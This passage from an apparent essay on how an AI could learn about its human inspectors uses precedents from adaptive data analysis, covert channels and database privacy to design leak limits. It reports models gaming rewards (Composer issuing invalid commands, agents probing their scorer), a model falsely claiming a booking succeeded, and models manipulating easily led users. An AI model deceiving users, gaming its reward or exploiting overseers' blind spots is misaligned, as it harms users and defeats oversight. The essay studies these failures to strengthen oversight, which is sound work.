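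Often the observer has to guess what the options were. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person switches off a robot. The person could have done nothing, so the robot should conclude that they preferred stopping it to letting it continue. Similarly, users who abandon a session halfway through give the AI evidence about where the session was heading. But the AI can get the options wrong. If users kept the second of two designs only because the first file wouldn't open, an AI that assumes they compared the two will infer a preference that doesn't exist.

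The formula also covers praise and punishment. Jeon and colleagues model praise as a sign that the robot did at least as well as the person expected, so a rejection can reveal what an inspector expected as well as what they want.

All this is useful for a robot that serves its owner. But when an inspector approves designs, the inferred r measures what the inspector approves of, and a flaw they never notice doesn't lower it. An AI that maximised this r would be optimising to pass inspection, which the independent audit is supposed to prevent.

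### Preferences visible in what people leave behind

An AI may be able to infer choices that nobody reported to it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that enters a room where Alice has been living. An unbroken vase stands in the middle of the floor. If Alice hadn't cared about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

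Their algorithm considers every history that could have led to the present state s₀ and asks how likely each would be if Alice's preferences were θ:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely. In a small simulated orchard, a robot with no instructions saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In another test, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The robot couldn't tell whether Alice wanted to run the train or get rid of batteries, but either explanation led it to keep the train supplied with batteries.

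The algorithm failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to go. The robot broke the vase because finding it intact there was no evidence of her wishes. The algorithm also needed hand-written descriptions of what to pay attention to, and exact knowledge of how the world behaves. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic but consider them necessary when the robot can learn only from the present state. Without knowing how the world behaves, the robot can't easily tell which features of the room were caused by people.

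A theorem prover may meet this requirement more easily than a household robot, at least for its own work. Suppose it finds one proof of a lemma in the institute's library. If it can work out which other proofs it would have offered, it can compare them with the one the institute kept, even if it has no memory of the session and nobody told it which proof was accepted. It would learn little from a lemma's absence if the institute had no reason to prove it.

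### The parallel with a reused test set

Statisticians have studied a similar leak for a decade. Machine-learning developers usually keep some data hidden as a test set, and use it to check whether a finished model has learned something general. Reusing the test set spoils it, because the developers learn something about the hidden data from each score and can end up with a model that suits that particular test. In the same way, an AI can learn something about the people inspecting its designs each time they accept or reject one, and can end up with designs that suit those particular inspectors.

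Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple limit on the damage. Suppose that any analysis fixed in advance has a probability of at most p of giving a misleading result on a random test set. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, it can take at most 2ᵏ values, so it can have led the analyst to at most 2ᵏ different analyses. Adding up their chances of failure gives

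P(misleading result) ≤ 2ᵏ × p

Suppose that any bad design, fixed in advance, would fool a randomly chosen panel of inspectors one time in a million. After the institute chooses one of 16 answers, which reveals at most 4 bits, the AI's chance of fooling the panel with its next design is at most 16 in a million. After 10 bits it is at most about one in a thousand. After 20 bits the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. An institute that chose one answer from 16 each working day would reach that point in five days.

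The AI won't necessarily be able to fool anybody by Friday, since most of those 20 bits will usually have nothing to do with the inspectors' weaknesses. The formula protects against an AI learning the quirks of one panel, because it takes p as an average over the panels the institute might have drawn. It can't help with a design that exploits a weakness all humans share, because that design would fool every panel and its p would be close to 1 before any feedback.

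Dwork and colleagues also define max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output can raise the probability of any dataset. It is stricter than the average measures, and its guarantee still holds when each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. Mutual information is weaker, for much the same reason Smith gave. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), limiting mutual information controls overfitting on average but doesn't give the high-probability guarantees that the other methods do.

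Coarser feedback makes k smaller. Thresholdout, a method that Dwork and colleagues propose, compares a model's performance on the training data with its performance on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developer gets only a confirmation, which is one bit. If the model has overfitted, the developer gets a number with noise added. A second method works because a transcript of mostly identical answers has a short description. If an institute passes on up to 250 verdicts but stops after the fifth rejection, there are about 8 billion possible transcripts, so the limit is 33 bits instead of 250.

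#### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have the same difficulty with a public leaderboard. Entrants submit lists of predicted labels, and the organiser scores them against hidden ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses nothing but the scores:

1. Submit many random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

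Each surviving list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the combined list should be right on about 61% of those labels and 50% of any others.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise to repeat the old score. Because scores run from 0 to 1, there can be only so many improvements of a given size. Their proof counts the bits needed to describe any possible history of t submissions with a margin of η:

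B = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η)

The Ladder is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 0.01, its responses to 1,000 submissions can carry about 1,900 bits. Exact scores on 4,000 labels carry up to 12 bits each, or 12,000 bits for 1,000 submissions, which is more than enough to encode all the labels. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

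When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. How often the organiser releases a new score matters more than how precise the score is, since an extra decimal place adds only a few bits.

An institute could use the same rule on a single long-running problem, such as reducing the drag of a hull, by telling the AI only when a design clearly beats the best so far. The rule is harder to apply to a stream of unrelated problems, which have no common scale. Kaggle's own precaution is easier to adapt. It ranks the final entries on a second set of hidden labels that were not used for earlier scores. An institute could reserve some inspectors whose verdicts never reach the AI. If designs pass the regular panel much more often than the reserved one, the AI has probably learned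 something about the regular panel.

### Systems trained on acceptance

Some commercial AI systems now learn continuously from whether people accept their answers. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company trains the model with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn a high reward. In a simplified version of its scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

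0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that someone will accept it is above a quarter. Jain writes that the model presumably develops an internal estimate of that chance, though nobody told it to. That estimate is a human model, since it predicts what people will accept.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the gain came from holding back suggestions that people would have rejected, so the model mostly got better at predicting people rather than at writing code.

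Systems like this also need a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which documents a software framework for this kind of training, describes an editor plugin that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The plugin therefore also records a rejection when the user has stepped away from the keyboard. The model can't distinguish these rejections from real disapproval. This noise lowers the leakage per verdict, but it averages out over millions of verdicts.

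In March 2026 Cursor described doing the same with Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. It measures success partly by whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. The signal is noisy, so training needs large batches.

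Composer also learned things that its developers hadn't meant to teach. They discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so training favoured deliberately issuing one to avoid a penalty on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Both behaviours depend on how the company collects and scores verdicts, so the rewards had revealed something about the company itself. An AI may also seek this information. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a security incident had tried to learn how their scorer worked.

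Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which is a sensible improvement for an ordinary product. But if a domain-restricted AI were tailored this way, everything the verdicts reveal would be about one set of people.

A verdict may also measure something other than what the developers care about. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could have favoured many short, simple suggestions, so the company also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. Early versions of its training then produced overlong completions with too many comments, and the company had to add a penalty for those.

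#### Feedback that rewards flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a larger failure, an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company had earlier conceded, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI hasn't isolated the effect of the buttons, so the case only suggests that users' verdicts contributed to the flattery.

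In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book travel, and the booking tool, which users couldn't see, returned an error. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error. After a few rounds of training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip.

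In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Each user's description contained hints about whether they were easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users were easily led, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate answers.

Picking one user in 50 takes about 5.6 bits, and here the prompt already contained those bits. The ratings added only what each type of person would approve of. A domain-restricted AI wouldn't receive a description of its users, but it could recognise a team by its habits, as the chess network recognised players. If one team accepts long calculations without checking them, training on verdicts could teach the AI to save its weakest calculations for that team.

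Behaviour aimed at a few people is also hard to catch. If it appears in 2% of sessions, an auditor who reads 30 sessions at random has a 55% chance of seeing none of it. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original model. Adding safety training throughout did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

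The users in these experiments were language models, the researchers had designed their responses to be exploitable, and every conversation was in ordinary language. So the results don't show how quickly a theorem prover would learn to exploit a real inspector. The booking case is the more worrying one for a theorem prover because it required no insight into anyone's character. The model only had to learn that users gave worse ratings when it reported a failure they couldn't see for themselves.

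### Discarding and rebuilding systems

Developers could avoid all of this by never sending the AI a verdict, but their verdicts would still influence which AI they use. If a system produces flawed designs in testing, they will reject it and build another. This favours systems that happen to fool the inspectors. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker than optimisation inside the system because it happens less often.

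Developers who only discard and replace systems pass on few bits. Choosing one of 16 versions conveys at most 4 bits and, by the same argument as before, raises the chance of ending up with a version that fools the inspectors by at most a factor of 16. Training on 1,000 verdicts puts up to 1,000 bits into a system, and the corresponding limit, a factor of 2^1,000, is too large to rule anything out. Cursor does both with Composer. Each five-hour cycle of training uses billions of tokens from people's interactions with it and ends in a single decision about whether to release the result.

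The outer loop is more dangerous when good systems are harder to build. Suppose developers keep building new versions of an AI, none of which has a model of people, until one passes inspection. If half of the versions produce good designs, 45% produce designs with flaws that inspectors notice, and 5% produce designs with flaws that they miss, the chance that the accepted version is a bad one is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If only 1% produce good designs and 5% still produce designs with flaws that inspectors miss, the chance is 0.05 / 0.06, or 83%.

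Repairing a system is riskier than replacing it. In the first example, suppose the developers fix the versions with visible flaws, and that half the repairs remove the flaw while the other half merely hide it. The share of passing versions that are bad rises from 9% to 27.5%. A repair also carries more information than a decision to discard. When developers rewrite part of a program after reading an inspector's complaints, their choices may contain thousands of bits, all influenced by what that inspector noticed. So Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is convincing for discarding systems but less convincing for debugging them, which is a large part of most development.

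The OpenAI update also went through an outer loop. Before release, some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small number of users tried it and liked it. OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The model had been trained partly on users' approval, and OpenAI then relied on users' approval to decide whether to release it, so the release check wasn't independent of the training.

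## Timing, batching and the limits set on covert channels

Engineers who build secure computers have had to accept some leaks since the 1970s, because closing every one would have made the machines too slow to use. They learned to measure each leak, decide how much leakage they could tolerate, and slow any leak that exceeded that limit. An institute could apply these methods most easily to the timing of its problems, since it can change when it sends a problem without changing the problem itself.

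### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to keep that data from the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. The term now usually implies a sender who uses the path deliberately, against the rules. Lampson noted that if the program affects the machine at all, a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

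Lampson proposed that the program remember nothing from one call to the next, and that the customer fix in advance everything an outsider could observe about it, including the bill and the load on the machine. The operating system would then enforce that load, for example by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity. Lampson expected this to be inefficient. For a customer who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner also concluded in 1975 that closing the channels completely would slow a system unreasonably.

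### The 1985 thresholds

The US Department of Defense (1985) gave figures for tolerable leakage in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for computers that hold both secret and less secret material. The main worry was a Trojan horse, a program that does an ordinary job for a user with a security clearance while covertly sending information to someone without one.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the standard, called a channel's bandwidth "high" if it "exceeds a rate of one hundred (100) bits per second". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the Department didn't think a machine should be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a terminal could print it. The Department judged channels of "less than one (1) bit per second" to be "acceptable in most application environments". Wherever possible, a system also had to be able to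 record the use of any channel faster than "one (1) bit in ten (10) seconds".

These limits are very high for a domain-restricted AI. A channel of 1 bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day. The 20 bits in the 2019 critic's example would take 20 seconds at that rate, and a little over three minutes at the rate where recording begins. An institute that keeps one of 16 designs each day reveals at most 4 bits a day, or about 0.00005 bits per second, which is too slow to require recording under the 1985 standard.

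### How analysts found and measured channels

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to apply the standard. One of its methods uses a table called a shared resource matrix. Analysts list the operations a program can request and the pieces of shared information inside the system, then mark which operations read or modify each piece. If a secret program can modify something an unclassified program can read, the two might be able to communicate through it. The analysts then look for a practical way to do so, because many suspected channels turn out to be unusable. Automatic tools produced many false alarms. One reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

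Another method, noninterference analysis, tests whether one user can affect another at all. The analyst removes the first user's actions from the record and checks whether the second user would have received the same outputs. Millen (1987) showed that models of this kind detect a flow of information exactly when the corresponding channel has a capacity above zero.

An institute could draw up a similar matrix for its own interface. Its staff can affect when a problem arrives, how many arrive together, how much computing time the AI gets and whether a problem is sent again. The institute would ask whether the AI can detect each of these.

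The next step was to estimate each channel's capacity, which in this field means the highest error-free rate in bits per second. One of Gligor's examples uses a table in which the operating system lists files in use. A sender fills the table to signal a 1 and leaves space to signal a 0, and the receiver tries to open a file to see whether there is room. On the test machine, setting the signal took 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading it and preparing for the next one took 12.1, and switching between the two programs took 6:

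rate = 1000 / (3.05 + 12.1 + 6) = 47.3 bits per second

This simple formula assumes that the sender uses 0s and 1s equally often. If one symbol is much quicker to send, a clever sender will use a code that favours it. A more exact method counts N(t), the number of different messages that take exactly time t to send, and calculates

C = the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows

For the file table this gives 47.6 bits per second, almost the same. Both calculations assume that the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves and lose no time coordinating, so a real leak would be slower.

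### Closing, slowing and auditing

Gligor summarised the standard's advice roughly as follows.

| Estimated rate | What the designers should do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 bits per second | Accept the channel |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Close it if possible, otherwise audit its use |
| Above 1 bit per second | Close it if possible, otherwise slow it to 1 bit per second or less and audit its use |

Designers can close a channel by giving each security level its own share of a resource, such as memory, but that wastes whatever one level doesn't use. Closing a channel can also disrupt ordinary software. In the UNIX operating system, a user can't delete a directory that still contains files. A secret program can send a bit by putting a file in a directory or taking it out, and an unclassified program can read the bit by trying to delete the directory. Gligor estimates that this channel carries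 about half a bit per second. To close it, designers would have to change the deletion rule, which existing programs may rely on.

System designers can slow a covert channel by adding noise or delay. Extra programs that alter the shared information at random can cut a typical channel's rate by up to about 75%, though they also use computing time. Delaying only error messages affects performance less. It slows a sender that signals by filling a table, because that channel depends on the receiver getting errors, but it has little effect on ordinary users, who rarely see them.

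Auditing leaves a channel open and tries to deter people from using it. Gligor thought auditing would often be difficult, because the same operations serve innocent and covert purposes. Even if auditors detect a transmission, they generally can't tell what it contained, since the sender may have encrypted it. An institute would have an easier job in one respect, because it already holds the complete transcript and can test how well another system guesses the institute's secrets from it.

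Gligor observed that no particular policy justified the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. He noted that a channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak up to 18 satellite images an hour, but that is less than 0.2% of a collection of 10,000, and an audit would probably catch anyone who used the channel for longer. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, however, could leak a 64-bit encryption key in less than 11 minutes. For a key that lasts an eight-hour session, he suggested a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before all of it has leaked.

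### Why a low rate does not protect a short secret

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, took this objection further. They imagined a noiseless channel that slows down every time somebody uses it. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the capacity is

C = the limit of n / (2ⁿ − 1) as n grows = 0

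Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units. Capacity describes the long-run rate, so it doesn't show whether a short message can get through.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed using a small message criterion alongside capacity, which remains a good measure for long files. The criterion sets how many bits a system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. For example, a designer might decide that an outsider must not be able to obtain a 10-bit message within a week with more than a certain accuracy.

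The two-purpose institute's fixed purpose contains only 1 bit of information, so the average leakage per second falls towards zero the longer the AI watches. If the institute sends one problem a day, it reveals 0.92 bits in 100 days. That is about a millionth of the rate at which the 1985 standard begins to require auditing, yet by then the AI guesses the purpose correctly 98% of the time. If the institute instead required the AI's chance of guessing correctly to stay below 75% over its whole lifetime, it could send at most ten problems, which give a 73% chance.

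### Defences against timing leaks

A program needs some kind of clock to read a timing channel. Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that advances only as that program does work. Gligor describes a refinement called fuzzy time, which randomises the relationship between the virtual clock and real time. It reduced performance by only about 5% to 6% on a VAX computer.

Random noise hides a pattern less well the more often the pattern recurs. Suppose an engineer sends a problem at nine every morning, and software delays it by a random amount of up to six hours. The AI can learn little about the engineer's habits from one arrival. But the delays average three hours, with a standard deviation of 104 minutes, so after 100 days the AI can estimate the usual sending time to within about 10 minutes by averaging the arrival times.

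Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, dealt with a different problem. When an unclassified system sends a message to a secret one, it needs an acknowledgement to know that the message arrived. But the secret system could signal by varying how quickly it acknowledges. The Pump sits between the two:

1. The unclassified system sends a message to the Pump.
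2. The Pump stores the message and sends back an acknowledgement after a random delay.
3. The Pump delivers the message to the secret system when that system is ready.
4. The secret system acknowledges the message, and the Pump deletes its copy.

The random delay in the second step depends on a moving average of the secret system's recent response times. This stops the unclassified system from sending much faster than the secret one can receive, but gives it only weak, noisy information about any single response time. An institute could handle the AI's answers the same way. The AI would send a proof to a buffer, which would acknowledge it, so the AI wouldn't learn how soon somebody read the proof.

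In cryptography, running times can leak information that nobody is trying to send. UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) describes a decryption program that works through the bits of a secret key, multiplying twice for each 1 and once for each 0. Anyone who times the program learns something about the key. In 2009, Boris Köpf and Markus Dürmuth proposed rounding each running time up to one of a few fixed durations, called buckets. They combined this with blinding, which randomises every message before decryption so that an attacker can't choose revealing ones. For any given key, the measured times are then independent, so their order reveals nothing, as with the institute's independently chosen problems. With two buckets, a million measurements leak at most log₂ 1,000,001, or about 20 bits, instead of the million bits possible without blinding.

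Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers proposed predictive mitigation in 2010 for systems whose timing is harder to control. The simplest version releases one output per interval and holds back any that are ready early. If nothing is ready when an output is due, the prediction has failed, and the scheme doubles the interval and starts again. An observer can work out the schedule in advance, except for the times when predictions fail.

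The leakage therefore depends on how many failures there can be. If the first interval lasts one unit of time, the first failure takes at least 1 unit, the second at least 2 more, the third at least 4 more, and so on. After m failures, at least 2ᵐ − 1 units have passed, so in a running time of T there can be at most log₂(T + 1) failures. Each possible failure either happens at one of T moments or never happens, which takes at most log₂(T + 1) bits to describe. Multiplying the two gives

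leakage ≤ (log₂(T + 1))²

If the institute starts with one problem an hour, T is 8,760 after a year and the limit is about 170 bits. After ten years the limit is about 270 bits. If the institute could freely decide each hour whether to send a problem, the limits would be 8,760 bits after one year and 87,600 after ten.

The schedule also has to match how fast the institute can produce problems. An institute that starts with hourly releases will run out of problems on the first few nights and weekends, and soon the AI will receive only one every few days. It would do better to start with a realistic schedule, such as ten problems every morning, because timing leaks nothing as long as the institute keeps to the schedule.

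### A batching example

Suppose an institute sends one problem a day. If the problem can arrive in any minute, there are 1,440 possible arrival times, so by the counting bound its timing reveals at most log₂ 1,440 ≈ 10.5 bits. If software releases problems only at four fixed times, the limit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With one fixed time, the limit is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

| When the AI receives the problem | Limit per day | Limit over 250 days | Average wait |
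|---|---|---|---|
| Any minute | 10.5 bits | 2,620 bits | None |
| One of four times, six hours apart | 2 bits | 500 bits | 3 hours |
| One fixed time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 12 hours |

The average waits assume that people are equally likely to finish writing a problem at any hour. The four release times are like Köpf and Dürmuth's buckets but without the blinding. People still choose which release each problem goes into, so the limit grows by 2 bits with every problem.

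If the institute sends several problems a day, it must also fix how many go out together. A batch of 0 to 20 problems has 21 possible sizes, so its size can reveal up to 4.4 bits a day, more than the choice between four release times. The institute also has to send a batch every day, including weekends and holidays. Otherwise, whether a batch arrives can reveal up to 1 bit a day, and the pattern of public holidays would probably identify the country.

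Fixing the batch size wastes capacity. Suppose that new problems arise independently at an average of ten a day, and that each daily batch holds 15. On about one day in twenty, more than 15 new problems arise and some have to wait. On average, five of the 15 places are empty, and the institute has to fill them with padding that the AI can't distinguish from real problems.

Daily batching slows research most when each problem depends on the answer to the previous one. A ten-step investigation then takes at least ten days, even if the AI solves each step in seconds. The institute could send two batches a day at fixed times without the timing revealing anything.

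Giving the AI a fixed number of problems at a fixed time each day leaks nothing through timing or count, though the problems themselves can leak just as much as they would without batching. This holds only if the AI can't learn about timing in some other way, such as from how busy its hardware is. That is one reason to run it in a sandbox where every computation is repeatable.

### How far the precedent applies

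Covert-channel analysis assumes a sender who wants to leak and has agreed on the best possible code with the receiver, but an institute's staff have made no such agreement. They send a problem at 3:42 because they finished writing it at 3:41, and most of the 10.5 bits in the choice of minute are unrelated to the institute's goals. Staff can't reveal more by accident than a saboteur could send through the same interface, so the channel's capacity is a safe upper limit for both. But the capacity may be so far above the actual leakage that an institute spends a lot of effort on a channel that hardly matters.

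An AI in an earlier session could still be a willing sender. If it hides a message in a proof, and the institute shows that proof to a later session, the two sessions have a covert channel in Lampson's sense. The institute would then need to assume that the channel could be used at its full capacity.

Most of the 1985 standard concerns secrets flowing out of a protected area, whereas the institute worries about facts flowing into its AI. Gligor argued that the analysis works in both directions. His example is a payments program containing a Trojan horse that secretly takes instructions from an untrusted user and prints cheques it shouldn't. But Lampson's customer willingly gives the program private data and only wants to stop the program from passing it on. Confining an AI in that way does not stop it from learning about its users.

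The standard also relied on knowing what the secrets were. Each file had a classification label, so an analyst could check whether information passed from one classification to another. Nobody can attach such a label to the fact that inspectors skim long proofs, and the institute may not know that they do.

Facts about people also don't expire. Gligor's limit of 0.002 bits per second protects an encryption key because the key is useless after eight hours, but the way people tire and the kinds of error they overlook will be much the same in twenty years. An AI that keeps what it learns can collect such facts slowly, so a limit on the rate only delays the leak. The institute needs a limit on the total amount of information leaked.

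## From auditing database queries to a privacy budget

Managers of confidential databases spent decades checking queries one at a time before researchers gave them a way to limit the total information leaked by all the answers. A statistical database holds records about people, such as salaries or diagnoses. It answers questions about groups and is meant to keep each person's record secret. The observer is the analyst who asks the questions, and the secret is what one record contains.

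### Trackers

A database might refuse questions about very small groups to protect the people in them. It must then also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because an analyst could subtract the answer from the grand total to learn about the few people left out. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that these two rules give very little protection, using the example of an invented college with 12 employees, five of them women.

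| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

The database answers only questions that cover between two and ten people. An analyst who knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science can't ask for that group's total salary, because the group has one member. But the analyst can ask for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and then for the total salary of women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The first question covers five people and the second covers four, so the database answers both. Dodd earns the difference, $15,000.

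This attack needs a new pair of questions for each victim. Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, a single group T that works on everybody. If C is the group the analyst isn't allowed to ask about, then

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

Together, the first two totals on the right count every employee once and the members of C one extra time. If T is the college's seven men, the analyst gets 119 + 90 − 194 = 15 thousand dollars. Every group in the calculation is large enough for the database to answer queries about it.

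If the database refuses queries about groups smaller than k, a general tracker exists whenever the database holds at least 4k people of at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds. Most databases meet that condition easily. In one medical database, ten characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Raising k doesn't help much, because a pair of trackers used together works until k reaches a third of the database, and by then the database refuses most of the queries a researcher would want to make. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't provide both complete secrecy and exact statistics for arbitrary groups.

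An institute that checks its problems one at a time would repeat the college's mistake, because problems that are harmless alone may reveal something together. The matching pairs of problems, for example, revealed a battery institute only when the observer saw both problems in a pair.

### Refusals that leak

The natural improvement is to keep a record of past questions. An auditor, usually a program, checks each new question together with all the earlier answers and refuses it if the combination would expose somebody. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give two reasons this works badly. The check can take more computing than is feasible, and if analysts can phrase questions freely enough, there may be no procedure that decides whether two questions form an attack.

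Even a small case is awkward to audit, because whether the answers expose someone's value depends on what values the data can take. Lecture slides by Shmatikov, *Query Auditing*, give the equations x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the unknowns can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many solutions and nobody's value is exposed. If each unknown must be 0 or 1, the only solution is x = y = 0 and w = z = 1, so every value is exposed.

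The other reason is that a refusal itself reveals information, as Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim pointed out in 2005. Shmatikov illustrates this with an example of Nissim's. An analyst asks for the sum of three people's values and gets 15, then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. If the largest value were 7, the analyst wouldn't know whose it was, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The auditor has a reason only if the largest value is 5, because then all three values must be 5, so the refusal reveals all three.

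In a second example, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop the analyst from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two. The analyst concludes that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100, since only an extreme sum would reveal them that precisely. The analyst then asks for the sum of the second and third values and gets 50. That rules out a second value near 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third lies between 49 and 50.

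Kenthapadi writes in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that an attacker could use some earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. To prevent this, he, Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to answer using only the past questions, the past answers and the new question. The analyst could work out the same decision, so a refusal tells the analyst nothing new. But the auditor must also refuse many questions whose true answers would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed an auditor that instead works out everything each refusal reveals and takes it into account when judging later questions.

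Suppose a security officer at a submarine institute removes every problem about hulls before the AI sees it. Ordinary engineering groups sometimes ask about pressure vessels, so an AI that has received 500 engineering problems and none about pressure vessels has a clue to the missing subject. A gap in the numbering of a batch is a plainer clue. A limit of 20 problems on any subject, the same for every institute, would not have this fault, because it would not depend on what the institute was hiding.

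### Reconstructing a whole database

Trackers exploit exact answers, so a database might protect people by giving slightly wrong ones. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong the answers need to be. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease. The analyst can name any group and receives the number of people in it whose bit is 1, with an error of at most E.

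Suppose the analyst has asked about every possible group and picks any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits. One group consists of the people whose true bit is 0 but whose bit in the chosen list is 1. The true count for that group is 0, and the count in the chosen list is the size of the group. The published answer is within E of both counts, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, at most 2E people have a true bit of 1 and a chosen bit of 0, so the chosen list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the analyst gets at least 960 of them right.

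Nobody can ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical attack. For a database of n people, it uses roughly n(log n)² random groups and recovers nearly all the bits, provided the errors stay well below √n. With a million people, √n is 1,000, so an error of 50 people in each answer would look cautious but protect almost nobody.

Dwork and Roth state this as a law: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way." They stress that it applies to every method of protection. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* covers reconstruction as well as tracing attacks, which determine whether a known person's record is in the data. After geneticists showed that published averages could reveal whether someone was in the group with a disease, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust stopped publishing such averages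 from the studies they funded.

### Differential privacy

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition that has since become the standard one. It concerns the procedure M that produces the answers, which must involve some randomness. Take any two databases x and y that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

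P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(y) is in S) + δ

If δ is 0, one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1 that factor is 1.11, and with ε = 1 it is 2.72. The allowance δ should be tiny, because a procedure that published a few people's complete records at random could satisfy the definition with δ around 1/n.

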